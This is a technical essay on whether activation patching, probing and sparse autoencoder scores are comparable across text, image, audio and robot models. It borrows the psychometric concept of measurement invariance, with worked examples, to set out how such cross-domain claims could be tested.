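# Testing whether interpretability methods measure the same thing across architectures and modalities

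## Three ways of reading a network, and what can change when they are moved

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Much of this work uses three procedures to study the network's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Activation patching replaces an internal state with one from another input and records how the output changes. Probing trains a small classifier to predict some property from the internal state. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers developed or standardised all three largely on text models and now use them on models of images, sound, sensor readings and robot action. It is unclear how far scores from different kinds of model are comparable.

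Suppose a researcher patches one layer of a text model and gets a score of 0.6, meaning that the patch restored 60% of the preference for the right answer. The same procedure on an image model gives 0.3. The score depends on how the researcher damaged the input, which was a sentence in one case and a picture in the other. So the researcher can't tell from the two scores alone whether the layer matters half as much to the image model's answer or whether the difference comes from the damage.

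### Inside a transformer

The usual text model is a transformer. It first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper describing an interpretability tool for non-experts, gives the example of "Colosseum", which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation.

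A layer has two parts. Attention lets each position draw on the vectors at other positions, in text models only earlier ones. The feed-forward block, also called an MLP, then transforms each position's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its result to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer $\ell$ as

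$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

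### Activation patching

In the standard example, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use, the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in". The procedure takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
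3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one chosen component with the saved clean one.

The usual metric is the logit difference, LD, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The score is the restored fraction:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If LD is 4 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after the patch, the score is (2 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6.

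A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean preference. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) uses the same fraction in a model that takes images and text. Other papers use slightly different formulas under similar names. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies a model without attention, notes that scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and takes the absolute value of the denominator. If the clean run favours the right answer less than the corrupted run does, a patch that fully restores the clean preference scores 1 with the ordinary formula and −1 with the modified one.

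Researchers normally take a high patching score to show that the model relies on what a component carries. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) interpret the score more precisely in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean activations they replace are necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other. If an answer needs components A and B together, restoring only one does not recover the answer, although both are necessary. The score also reflects only what differs between the two prompts. Patching between a sentence about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden finds components that handle which leader it is, but misses any that register "the answer is a country", because they do the same thing in both runs.

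Suppose LD in the image model is 4 on the clean picture, −6 on the corrupted one and −3 after the patch. The score is then 3/10, or 0.3. The patch raised LD by 3 in both models, and the scores differ only because corruption lowered LD by 10 logits in the image model and by 5 in the other. The equal increases don't show that the two layers matter equally, because a one-logit change may not mean the same thing in both models.

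Here, the instrument is an interpretability method together with all its settings: the inputs, the site in the network, the metric and the controls. The object is the model. A gap between two scores can come from a change in either, and moving to a new kind of model usually changes both. To isolate the instrument's effect, one has to keep the model fixed, as Zhang and Nanda did with the language model GPT-2 XL. They asked which feed-forward layers carry facts about a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, and corrupted the prompt in two ways, by adding random noise to the subject's token vectors or by swapping in another subject. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16. With the swap, that peak barely appeared, and the noise peak was two to five times as high, depending on how many layers they patched together. The gap between 0.6 and 0.3 is a factor of two, the bottom of that range. There is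 no fixed conversion factor, because on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, the swap gave the more concentrated result.

### Probing

A probe leaves the model alone. The researcher freezes the model, records its activations $h$ on many labelled inputs, and trains only a small predictor on top:

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

Training sets the weights $W$ and the offset $b$. The function $g$ turns the result into class probabilities, or leaves it unchanged when the target is a plain number.

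Say a researcher records $h$ for 1,000 sentences labelled by tense and trains the probe on 800 of them. If the probe labels 190 of the remaining 200 correctly, its score is 95%.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) sorts interpretability methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene in it. Probing only observes. A probe's score is evidence that information is present, or decodable, in the sense that a probe of this form can recover it. Barez and colleagues warn against inferring more than this, because later layers may never use the information, and a low score may mean only that the probe was too simple to extract it.

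Information can be present in a network's activations where the network makes little use of it. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count squares and rectangles in simple images, then applied linear probing and activation patching. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the CLS token, an extra position that gathers information from the whole image for the final classification. Yet patching that token between images with different counts didn't change the prediction until the final layers. The reverse happened at the positions of the objects, where the middle-layer probe recovered the count poorly but patching one object's activation could flip the model's answer from 1 to 2. A high probe score and a low patching score at the same site don't contradict each other, because the two methods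 are meant to measure different properties, or constructs. Probing measures whether information is present, and patching measures whether the model uses it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, holds that a model packs more concepts into its activations than it has dimensions, by giving each concept a direction of its own that slightly overlaps the others. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

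$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}z$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, typically one that sets negative values to zero. The researcher trains both parts together to minimise, on average over many activations,

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term penalises the total size of the entries in $z$, which pushes most of them to zero. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ to balance the two terms. The columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ are the dictionary. Researchers usually fix each column's length at 1, because otherwise training could shrink $z$ and enlarge the columns to match, which would lower the penalty without making $z$ sparser.

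Say an activation has 768 numbers and the dictionary has 6,144 entries, eight times as many. On the word "Colosseum", perhaps 40 entries are nonzero, and one of them is also active on "Parthenon" and "Pantheon".

A researcher might label that entry "ancient buildings" and call it a feature. The basic scores are reconstruction error and the number of active entries. It takes further assumptions to conclude from good scores that the dictionary has found the model's own units of representation, though people commonly draw that conclusion. Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary methods can recover interpretable features even without superposition, so a readable dictionary doesn't confirm the superposition hypothesis that motivated it. They also raise the possibility that an SAE contains features the original model lacks.

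### What changes outside text transformers

Barez and colleagues trace circuit analysis, the search for small subnetworks that carry out a task, to the convolutional image network InceptionV1, so interpretability did not begin with text. But the procedures took their settled form in work on text, down to which words to swap and which number to read off. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes patching as a technique developed for text-only models and calls its extension to images non-trivial.

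One reason is the way images are split into tokens. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Huang and Chang drew their shapes to line up with the patch grid, so they could delete an object by emptying one to three patches. This is harder with photographs. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) observe that image information is spread over many patches, so the corruption can't be confined to a single patch. They use pictures in which software has removed the whole object, such as a zebra, and filled in a plausible background.

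Text is also discrete and has ready substitutes, so swapping one landmark for another gives an ordinary sentence. Pixels and electrode readings vary continuously, and researchers have to construct the contrast themselves. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* reports adding noise of three standard deviations to every visual token, enough to reduce accuracy to chance. That is a much more severe change than painting out one animal, but both are called corruption. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) takes its contrast from the recordings, patching activations from speech a person vocalised into a run on speech the person only imagined.

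The output may not be a vocabulary token. In the image-text model OpenCLIP, a class logit is the dot product of an image vector and a text vector. *From Semantics to Readout* (2026) patches an audio-language model that answers with the time a sound occurs, and scores the patch by whether the start time moves towards the clean or the corrupted answer. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, patch two robot-control models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which turn random noise into a sequence of movements over several steps. Their metric is the squared error in one of these steps. They subtract the corrupted run's error from the patched run's, so a helpful patch gives a negative number. Because they don't divide this difference by the clean–corrupted gap, the result is not a fraction of that gap.

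This matters more than a change of units usually would, because the argument for logit difference (LD) as a natural unit doesn't carry over to the robot. Heimersheim and Nanda favour LD because components add to the residual stream, and each addition shifts LD by a roughly fixed amount. Probability lacks this property, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Squared error lacks it too, because the same shift in the prediction changes the error more when the prediction is far off.

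Networks also differ in their wiring. Vision transformers have the same additive residual stream as text models, so a patching site can carry over even when the corruption doesn't. The correspondence is looser for other architectures. Convolutional networks have no attention, and Mamba updates a hidden state as it moves along the sequence. In mixture-of-experts models, a router sends each activation to a few of many feed-forward blocks, so a patch can change which blocks the router picks in later layers. Even in the two robot models, "layer 5" refers to different kinds of places. The action module of π0.5 shares its attention with the layers that process the instruction, whereas GR00T N1.7 has dedicated layers for drawing on the instruction and by default takes in the language tokens only at every fourth layer.

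Finally, outputs can alter later inputs. This happens mildly in text generation, where each new token joins the prompt, but most analyses stop at one token. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) describes how robot models of this kind commonly operate. The model produces a chunk of actions, the robot carries out the first few and discards the rest, and the model plans again from new observations. A patch that changes one movement therefore changes what the cameras record next, and so the input to every later run.

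### Three claims that travel together

Papers that apply a method to a new domain can easily conflate three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that the procedure runs, meaning that the code overwrites the activation or the training loss falls, and the procedure outputs a number. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that methods from language models extend to multimodal ones with moderate adjustments, which is mostly a claim that the procedures run.

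Whether the number measures the same construct in both places is a separate question. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) explains that success at the task can't settle it, because trained models that predict equally well may still measure different quantities. When a test measures the same construct in different populations, psychometricians call this measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), which argues against evaluating AI with tests made for humans, treats this as necessary for valid comparisons between populations.

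Saying that two models share a mechanism is a claim about the models themselves. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats this as a separate problem, called interpretive equivalence, of deciding whether two models have a common interpretation without first having to specify it. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the idea, in which models converge on the same algorithm, from a strong version, in which their internal representations also converge. They find better support for the weak version.

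Comparing two models' scores can lead to the wrong conclusion about whether they share a mechanism. The models might run the same algorithm but score 0.6 and 0.3 because the corruptions differed, or they might run different algorithms and both score 0.6. Matching scores therefore need checking as much as different ones do.

Lin and colleagues report that causal tracing, a form of activation patching, places factual recall in the middle feed-forward layers of language models. In diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, they report that visual concepts such as artistic style are distributed across the layers of the denoising network. This contrast may well reflect a difference between the models, but it may also depend on how the inputs were corrupted. Zhang and Nanda found that the middle-layer peak in language models nearly disappeared when they swapped the subject for another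 instead of adding noise to it. Determining how much of the contrast comes from the models would require a comparison under matched corruptions.

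## What psychometrics requires before two groups are compared

Psychologists face this difficulty whenever they give one questionnaire to two populations. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, use the example of attitudes to immigration in Germany and the United States, with items asking how far people agree that immigrants should be welcome. If the German translation uses a milder word than the English, Germans will agree more readily than Americans who hold the same view. The German average can then be higher even if Germans are slightly less favourable overall, and the averages alone couldn't reveal the mistake.

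### The factor model

Nobody observes an attitude directly, so psychometricians treat it as a latent variable, a hidden quantity that influences the answers. The factor model describes that influence as a straight line for each item:

$$x = \tau + \Lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the list of one person's item scores, and $\eta$ (eta) is that person's standing on the construct. $\Lambda$ (capital lambda) holds the loadings, one per item when there is a single construct. An item's loading $\lambda$ is how many points its expected score rises when $\eta$ rises by 1. The intercepts $\tau$ (tau) are the expected scores at $\eta = 0$. The error $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is everything else that affects the scores, and it averages zero.

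A researcher observes only $x$ and estimates the loadings from how the items vary together. If people who score high on one item also tend to score high on another, then under the model this is because both items depend on $\eta$.

Measurement invariance is then a statement about distributions. Writing $F$ for the distribution of scores and $g$ for the group, Meredith defined it in 1993 as

$$F(x \mid \eta, g) = F(x \mid \eta).$$

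If a questionnaire is invariant, then once we know a person's $\eta$, learning their group doesn't help us predict their answers. The groups can still score differently, since Germans and Americans, for example, may well differ in $\eta$.

Take one item with a loading of 0.60 in both groups, and intercepts of 0.20 in group A and 0.35 in group B. For two people at $\eta = 0.5$, the expected scores are

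$$0.20 + 0.60 \times 0.5 = 0.50 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.35 + 0.60 \times 0.5 = 0.65.$$

These people have the same attitude, so the whole gap of 0.15 comes from the intercepts. If the average $\eta$ is 0.5 in group A and 0.4 in group B, group B still averages 0.59 on the item against group A's 0.50, so ranking the groups by their item scores puts them in the wrong order. Comparisons within each group are still valid, because a rise of 0.5 in $\eta$ adds 0.30 to the score in both.

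Halving group B's loading to 0.30 destroys that too:

| $\eta$ | Group A | Group B, loading 0.60 | Group B, loading 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

At $\eta = 0.5$ the two groups now agree exactly, so anyone who checked the item only on people with middling attitudes would miss the problem. But group B scores 0.15 too high at the low end of the attitude scale and 0.15 too low at the high end. When only the intercepts differed, a researcher who knew the gap could subtract 0.15 from every score in group B. With unequal loadings, no single correction works for everyone. A rise of 0.5 in $\eta$ adds 0.30 points in group A and 0.15 in group B, and if attitude has the same covariance with age in both groups, the item's covariance with age will be half as large in group B.

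### Four levels of invariance

Some comparisons need less than the full definition, so psychometricians test for invariance in stages.

Configural invariance means that the same items reflect the same constructs in each group. The loadings and intercepts may differ freely between groups. Leitgöb and colleagues say the usual check is that the model fits acceptably in every group and that the standardised loadings reach about 0.3 to 0.4. Configural invariance alone does not justify any numerical comparison between the groups, because $\eta$ still has a separate unit and zero in each one.

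Metric invariance adds equal loadings, which gives $\eta$ a common unit. Researchers can then compare covariances and unstandardised regression coefficients, such as the slope relating attitude to age. They must also assume that age affects the answers only through $\eta$. If older people read one item differently from younger people with the same attitude, age will covary with that item for a reason other than attitude, even when the loadings are equal.

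For averages, the intercepts have to match as well, which is scalar invariance. With $\alpha$ for a group's mean of $\eta$ and equal loadings, the difference between the groups' average scores on an item is

$$\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A = (\tau_B - \tau_A) + \lambda(\alpha_B - \alpha_A).$$

Only when the first bracket is zero does the difference in scores reflect the difference in the construct and nothing else.

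Strict invariance also requires equal error variances. If the errors are normally distributed, it amounts to Meredith's full definition, whereas scalar invariance guarantees only the same expected score at each $\eta$. Leitgöb and colleagues say that most applied studies skip it because comparisons of latent means don't depend on it. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) find in *Does strict invariance matter?* that this is true less widely than people believe. With yes/no items, scalar invariance isn't enough even for comparing latent means, and comparing raw averages of yes/no or ordered-category items requires strict invariance. This is because error can push a person across the line between "no" and "yes", so the amount of error changes the proportion who say yes.

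| Level | Equal across groups | Comparison it licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which construct | None |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Covariances and unstandardised slopes |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Also latent means |
| Strict | Also the error variances | Also raw averages of categorical items |

### How researchers test the levels

Each level adds equality constraints to the one before, so the models are nested. A researcher fits the configural model to both groups at once, refits it with the loadings forced to be equal across groups, and then does the same with the intercepts while keeping the loadings equal. Adding constraints can't improve the fit, so the researcher looks at how much worse it gets at each step.

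The traditional measure is chi-square, which grows with the gap between the means and covariances in the data and those the model implies. A chi-square difference test checks whether the increase is larger than chance would produce, given the number of constraints. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* notes that critics object to the test's sensitivity to sample size. With enough respondents, even a trivial difference in loadings becomes statistically significant.

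Researchers therefore also look at the comparative fit index (CFI), which is normally between 0 and 1 and measures how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated. They usually accept the constraints if CFI falls by no more than about 0.01, a rule for which Leitgöb and colleagues cite Cheung and Rensvold (2002) and Chen (2007). *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* reports further limits for samples above 300, based on Chen's simulations. Loadings count as unequal if CFI falls by more than 0.01 and either RMSEA, a measure of misfit per degree of freedom, rises by more than 0.015 or SRMR, the typical size of the leftover correlations, rises by more than 0.03. For intercepts, *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* uses a tighter SRMR limit of 0.010, and adds that there is no consensus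 on the best indices or cut-offs.

The two approaches can give different results on the same data. *A Self-Determination Perspective in Healthcare* compared two professional groups of Italian health workers. CFI was 0.921 for the configural model, 0.918 with equal loadings and 0.909 with equal intercepts. The drops of 0.003 and 0.009 are both under the limit, so the study accepted scalar invariance. But chi-square rose by 45.58 and then by 106.52, each time for 18 constraints, and an ordinary difference test would reject both steps at the 0.001 level. The CFI rule also applies to each step separately, not to the total drop of 0.012 from the configural to the scalar model.

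Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, complains that researchers often don't properly test the configural model, which is the baseline for the later steps. In the Italian study that model had a chi-square of 1,191 on 440 degrees of freedom, so exact fit had failed before anyone added a constraint. The later steps therefore show only that equal loadings and intercepts don't make an imperfect model much worse. Because CFI summarizes the fit of the whole model, one badly fitting item among twenty may hardly change it.

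### Biased items and the need for an anchor

Researchers look for the biased item by testing for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when people from different groups who are equal on the construct respond differently to an item. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, distinguish DIF from impact, which is a real difference between the groups in the construct. DIF is uniform if the bias is the same at every level of the construct, as with the unequal intercepts above, and non-uniform if it changes with the level, as with the halved loading.

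The Mantel-Haenszel method is a standard test for right-or-wrong items. The researcher groups test takers by total score, compares the two groups' odds of a correct answer among people with the same total, and combines the results into one odds ratio. Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, explain that statistical significance isn't enough here either, because with a large sample even differences that barely affect anyone's total score will be significant. By the usual convention, DIF is moderate from an odds ratio of about 1.53 and large from about 1.89. If half of one group answers correctly, just under 40% of the other group does so at the moderate threshold and about 35% at the large one.

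Labels such as "negligible" and "large" depend on who set the cut-offs. One common measure for logistic regression is the extra share of variation that group membership explains. A value of 0.10 is negligible under the limits Zumbo and Thomas proposed in 1997 but large under those Jodoin and Gierl proposed in 2001.

Sorting people by total score assumes that the total is comparable across groups, which is what the researcher set out to check. This problem comes from the model itself. In the first version of the example, group B's intercept was 0.15 higher. With a loading of 0.60, raising everyone's $\eta$ in group B by 0.25 would have the same effect on the item score. A researcher therefore can't tell from this item alone whether the item is biased or group B is really higher on the construct.

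An anchor breaks the tie. If one item is known to work identically in both groups, any difference on it must be a difference in $\eta$, and this fixes the scale for judging the rest. But calling an item an anchor doesn't make it invariant. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items, all with a loading of 1, and write the bias of each in log-odds:

$$(0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$$

Three items are fair and two favour the second group. Suppose the researcher picks the fifth as the anchor. Its bias becomes zero by decree, the second group's average on the construct goes up by 0.8, and the biases now read

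$$(-0.8,\ -0.8,\ -0.8,\ -0.2,\ 0).$$

The three fair items look biased in the opposite direction. Both descriptions predict the same answers, so collecting more answers won't help us choose between them. Only the differences between items are the same under both. The fourth and fifth items are 0.2 apart in each description, which shows that at least one of them is biased but not which one.

A bias shared by every item is even harder to detect. If a translation made all five items 0.5 easier for one group, the data would look exactly the same as if the items were fair and that group's average were 0.5 higher.

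Many researchers choose anchors from the data. They start with a provisional set, test the other items against it, drop those that look biased and repeat until the set stops changing. This is circular, because the provisional anchors determine which items look biased, and those results determine the next anchors. Wallin and Huang warn that convergence doesn't show that the final set is invariant. Another approach is to choose the scale that minimizes the total absolute bias. For items with equal loadings, this sets the median bias to zero, which recovers the true biases in the example because three of the five items are fair. If the true biases had been (0, 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8), the same rule would have set the zero point at 0.6 and made the two fair items look biased.

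The data can identify anchors only under an assumption, usually that most items are fair. Independent evidence is better. Leitgöb and colleagues describe web probing, in which researchers ask respondents to explain how they understood an item. Unlike psychologists, interpretability researchers can also use networks whose mechanism is known because somebody built it in.

### When some items fail

Full invariance is rare in survey data. Under partial invariance, the researcher lets the loadings or intercepts of biased items differ between groups and holds those of the other items equal. Byrne and colleagues proposed in 1989 that two invariant items may be enough to compare latent means. Simulations since then have had mixed results. Leitgöb and colleagues cite some in which partial invariance was insufficient, and a detailed one by Pokropek and colleagues in 2019 in which it worked under various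 conditions. Even where two items are statistically enough, the researcher has to correctly identify which items are invariant.

Researchers can at least check how much the result depends on the choice of anchor items. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) compares racial groups by setting the average of White respondents to zero, holding anchor items equal across groups and letting the other items vary where they differ. It also fits a model that holds every item equal, as a benchmark. If the estimated difference between groups changes a lot between the two models, it depends on which items the researcher holds equal.

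Approximate methods do not require exact equality. In the Bayesian version, the researcher assumes in advance that the differences between groups' loadings and intercepts are small, for example normally distributed around zero with a variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1. Under that assumption, the intercept gap of 0.15 in the running example would be unremarkable, but the loading gap of 0.30 would be three standard deviations from zero. The method works well when many small differences cancel out, but when one item deviates a lot, the assumption pulls its estimate towards the average and distorts the estimates for the fair items. Leitgöb and colleagues add that the choice of variance can change the ranking of countries, even among models that all fit well.

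Alignment starts from the configural model and searches for group means and variances that minimize non-invariance without changing the model's fit. It works best when most items match and a few are far off. A short questionnaire rarely provides enough information to tell whether this pattern holds, so the researcher's choice of method partly determines the answer.

### Whether invariance is a precondition

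Some researchers dispute that groups must pass these tests before they can be compared. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that much non-invariance in international surveys is an arithmetical effect of scales with a fixed top and bottom. If nearly everyone in one country answers close to the maximum, their answers have little room to vary, so the items covary weakly and the loadings change. This happens in any culture, so a failed test does not settle whether people understood the questions differently. They also find non-invariance inconsequential in practice, because the scores still relate to other national characteristics as theory predicts. They support the arithmetical argument with a mathematical proof in *Against the Mainstream*, a reply to critics.

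Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. Among other arguments, they dispute the view that value questionnaires are formative, meaning that the items define the construct, as the prices in a basket define a price index. In the factor model the construct is reflective, meaning that it exists apart from the items and causes the answers. They say Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason for preferring the formative view and do not address the problems it creates for validating a questionnaire. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) state another objection in the title of their reply, *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*. In the running example, adding 0.15 to every score in group B leaves every correlation within that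 group unchanged, so the item could predict other variables well within each group and still put the groups in the wrong order.

A broader criticism is that groups can be compared meaningfully even when items behave differently across them. An average over items is well defined even when the gap between groups varies from item to item, much as a drug has an average effect even if it helps some patients more than others. On this view, the usual remedy, partial invariance, can be worse than the problem. If it frees different items for different countries, Poland and Germany may be compared on one set of questions and Poland and Austria on another. Critics add that an item may behave differently between groups because of something that belongs to the construct, in which case setting the item aside narrows what the questionnaire measures.

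The choice of scoring method sometimes makes no practical difference. Bratt, in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, analysed social and political trust among 546,954 respondents in 39 countries. Simple averages of the items, aggregated by country, were practically indistinguishable from factor scores that allowed for approximate invariance. This is reassuring for these trust questions, but two methods applied to the same answers can agree and still share a bias that affects every item.

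Much of the disagreement is about what a score represents. If it is defined as the average answer to a fixed set of questions, the averages can be compared directly, and the critics are right that invariance is not required. If it is evidence of something behind the answers, unequal intercepts are errors, and their cause matters little. For example, a ceiling on the scale may have nothing to do with cultural misunderstanding, but it still makes the same difference in attitude show up as fewer points in one country than in another. Claims that a layer "carries" an answer use scores in this second sense.

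### Language models as respondents

Researchers have begun to run these tests on language models. The two studies below used models' answers to questionnaires and did not examine activations.

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, a 2023 model, a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times. They treated the 100 runs as a population and compared the loadings with published ones from 470 people. One item, about being "inventive", is meant to measure open-mindedness, and its standardised loading on that trait was 0.60 for the humans and 0.25 for GPT-4. Squaring the loadings shows that the trait accounts for about 36% of the variation in the humans' answers to this item and about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's.

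The difference between these two numbers is weaker evidence than it looks, because a standardised loading falls when a population varies less on the trait, even if the item works the same way. A population with the human sample's unstandardised loading and error variance, but about an eighth of its variance in open-mindedness, would also produce 0.25. Repeated runs of one model could easily be that uniform, and 18 of the 60 items had to be left out because GPT-4's answers to them never varied. The failure of the factor structure is stronger evidence, since the item had no loading of 0.3 or more on any of the five traits. Sühr and colleagues also report that other set-ups, such as asking the model to adopt different personas, didn't produce invariance with humans.

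Reverse-worded items can make a model's average score on a personality questionnaire look human even if the model and humans share no trait. Agreeing with these items counts against the trait, so a model that picks 4 out of 5 every time scores 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones. If there are equally many of each, it averages 3, which falls within the range of human averages in one reference sample (2.89 to 3.66).

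Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested digital twins of particular people. Each twin is a language model that receives information about one person, such as earlier survey answers, and responds as that person would. Zhang and Ma replaced the factor model with a network in which the items are nodes and the links are the associations between them. They first tested configural invariance, which required the items to fall into the same clusters for humans and twins. They then compared loadings, or how strongly each item was tied to its cluster.

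On a 44-item personality questionnaire, the twins from Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced the expected five clusters with every kind of prompt, while those from Qwen 3.5 Plus did so with only one kind. None of the comparisons with humans passed the metric test. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings in twins and humans, and the twins' loadings were often stronger. Prompts with more relevant personal information gave better predictions of people's answers, but the loadings still didn't match.

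On a second, 60-item questionnaire, fewer than half of the items had loadings that differed between the groups, which Zhang and Ma count as partial metric invariance. But even the human answers didn't form five clean clusters, and the groups shared a common structure only after some items were removed. Removing the items that fitted worst may partly explain the better metric result.

Zhang and Ma didn't test scalar or strict invariance because the twins' answers vary much less than people's, which they expect to make the intercepts and error variances unequal automatically. In the factor model, a narrower spread alone doesn't imply this, since groups may differ in how widely $\eta$ varies. If the models squeeze their answers towards the middle of the scale, the intercepts and error variances do become unequal, but the unstandardised loadings also shrink. Without a test of the intercepts,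 the study gives no basis for comparing the average trait levels of people and their twins.

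## Turning invariance into a test for interpretability methods

Researchers could give language models the psychologists' tests almost unchanged, because a model can fill in a questionnaire. A layer can't, so to test a patching score for invariance, a researcher first has to define the comparison and then decide what stands in for the people, the questions and the two populations.

### Writing the claim down

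Suppose a researcher thinks that a text model and an image model both rely on the attention block halfway through the network to answer simple questions about a scene. Written out, the claim has four parts:

- **Construct:** how much the model's preference for the right answer depends on what the middle attention block carries.
- **Instrument:** activation patching of that block's output, from a clean run into a corrupted one. The corruption changes one detail of the scene, and the score is the restored fraction of the logit difference.
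- **Domains:** a transformer that reads descriptions of scenes, and one that sees pictures of them and chooses from the same answers.
- **Comparison:** presence, order or size.

A claim of presence is that the block carries some of the answer in both models. A claim of order is that it matters most for the same tasks in both. A claim of size is that it matters equally in both.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask for something similar in the language of causal inference. They want researchers to state the estimand (the exact quantity the method targets), the kind of intervention, and the equivalence class (the set of explanations that the evidence can't tell apart). In a pilot study, they compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with what the methods could establish. About half of the claims could be read as stronger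 than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", and they concede that using such verbs may just be a habit of the field.

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud also requires the researcher to register the prediction before generating the test data, then test it blind on held-out models. Without a registered prediction, a researcher whose scores don't match in size can switch to comparing their order, or from order to presence, and report whichever comparison worked.

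### Respondents, items and groups

The groups are the domains. For the respondents there are three candidates: inputs, components and whole models.

If inputs are the respondents, each scene gets a score on several items. To get these scores, the researcher might change the scene's colour, number of objects and their position in turn, and patch after each change. A study can use thousands of scenes, enough to fit the factor model and compare loadings and intercepts. But every description goes through the same text model and every picture through the same image model, so adding scenes won't extend the result to other models.

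A researcher can treat a model's components as respondents and tasks as items, then test whether the same attention heads are important across tasks. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which would be a reasonable sample size in psychology. But the heads were trained together and feed into one another, so a test that treats them as independent observations will overstate the certainty of its results.

To support a claim about text models and image models in general, a study needs to treat whole models as respondents and use tasks or concepts that exist in both domains as items. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) takes this view of behavioural tests and examines whether a test functions consistently across models, languages and deployment settings. However, researchers rarely have many models. Suppose they have three of each kind, and every text model scores higher than every image model. Six models can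 be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those splits are this extreme (the observed one and its mirror image). An exact permutation test therefore can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, however large the gap. Six respondents are also far too few to estimate loadings. Retraining one model with different random seeds raises the count, but the copies share an architecture and training data, so they represent one kind of text model rather than text models in general.

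### What the levels require

Configural invariance here requires both domains to have a corresponding site in the network, a corresponding unit to intervene on (such as a word and an image patch), and an output that scores both the right and wrong answers. A vision transformer has an attention block that corresponds to the text model's, but a convolutional network has none, so this particular claim can't be stated for it.

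Metric invariance requires that equal changes in the construct produce equal changes in the score. The restored fraction can fail this requirement when the corruption is harsher in one domain. In the earlier patching example, a one-logit increase raised the restored fraction by 0.2 in the text model and 0.1 in the image model. If a logit means the same thing in both models, a unit of restored fraction does not.

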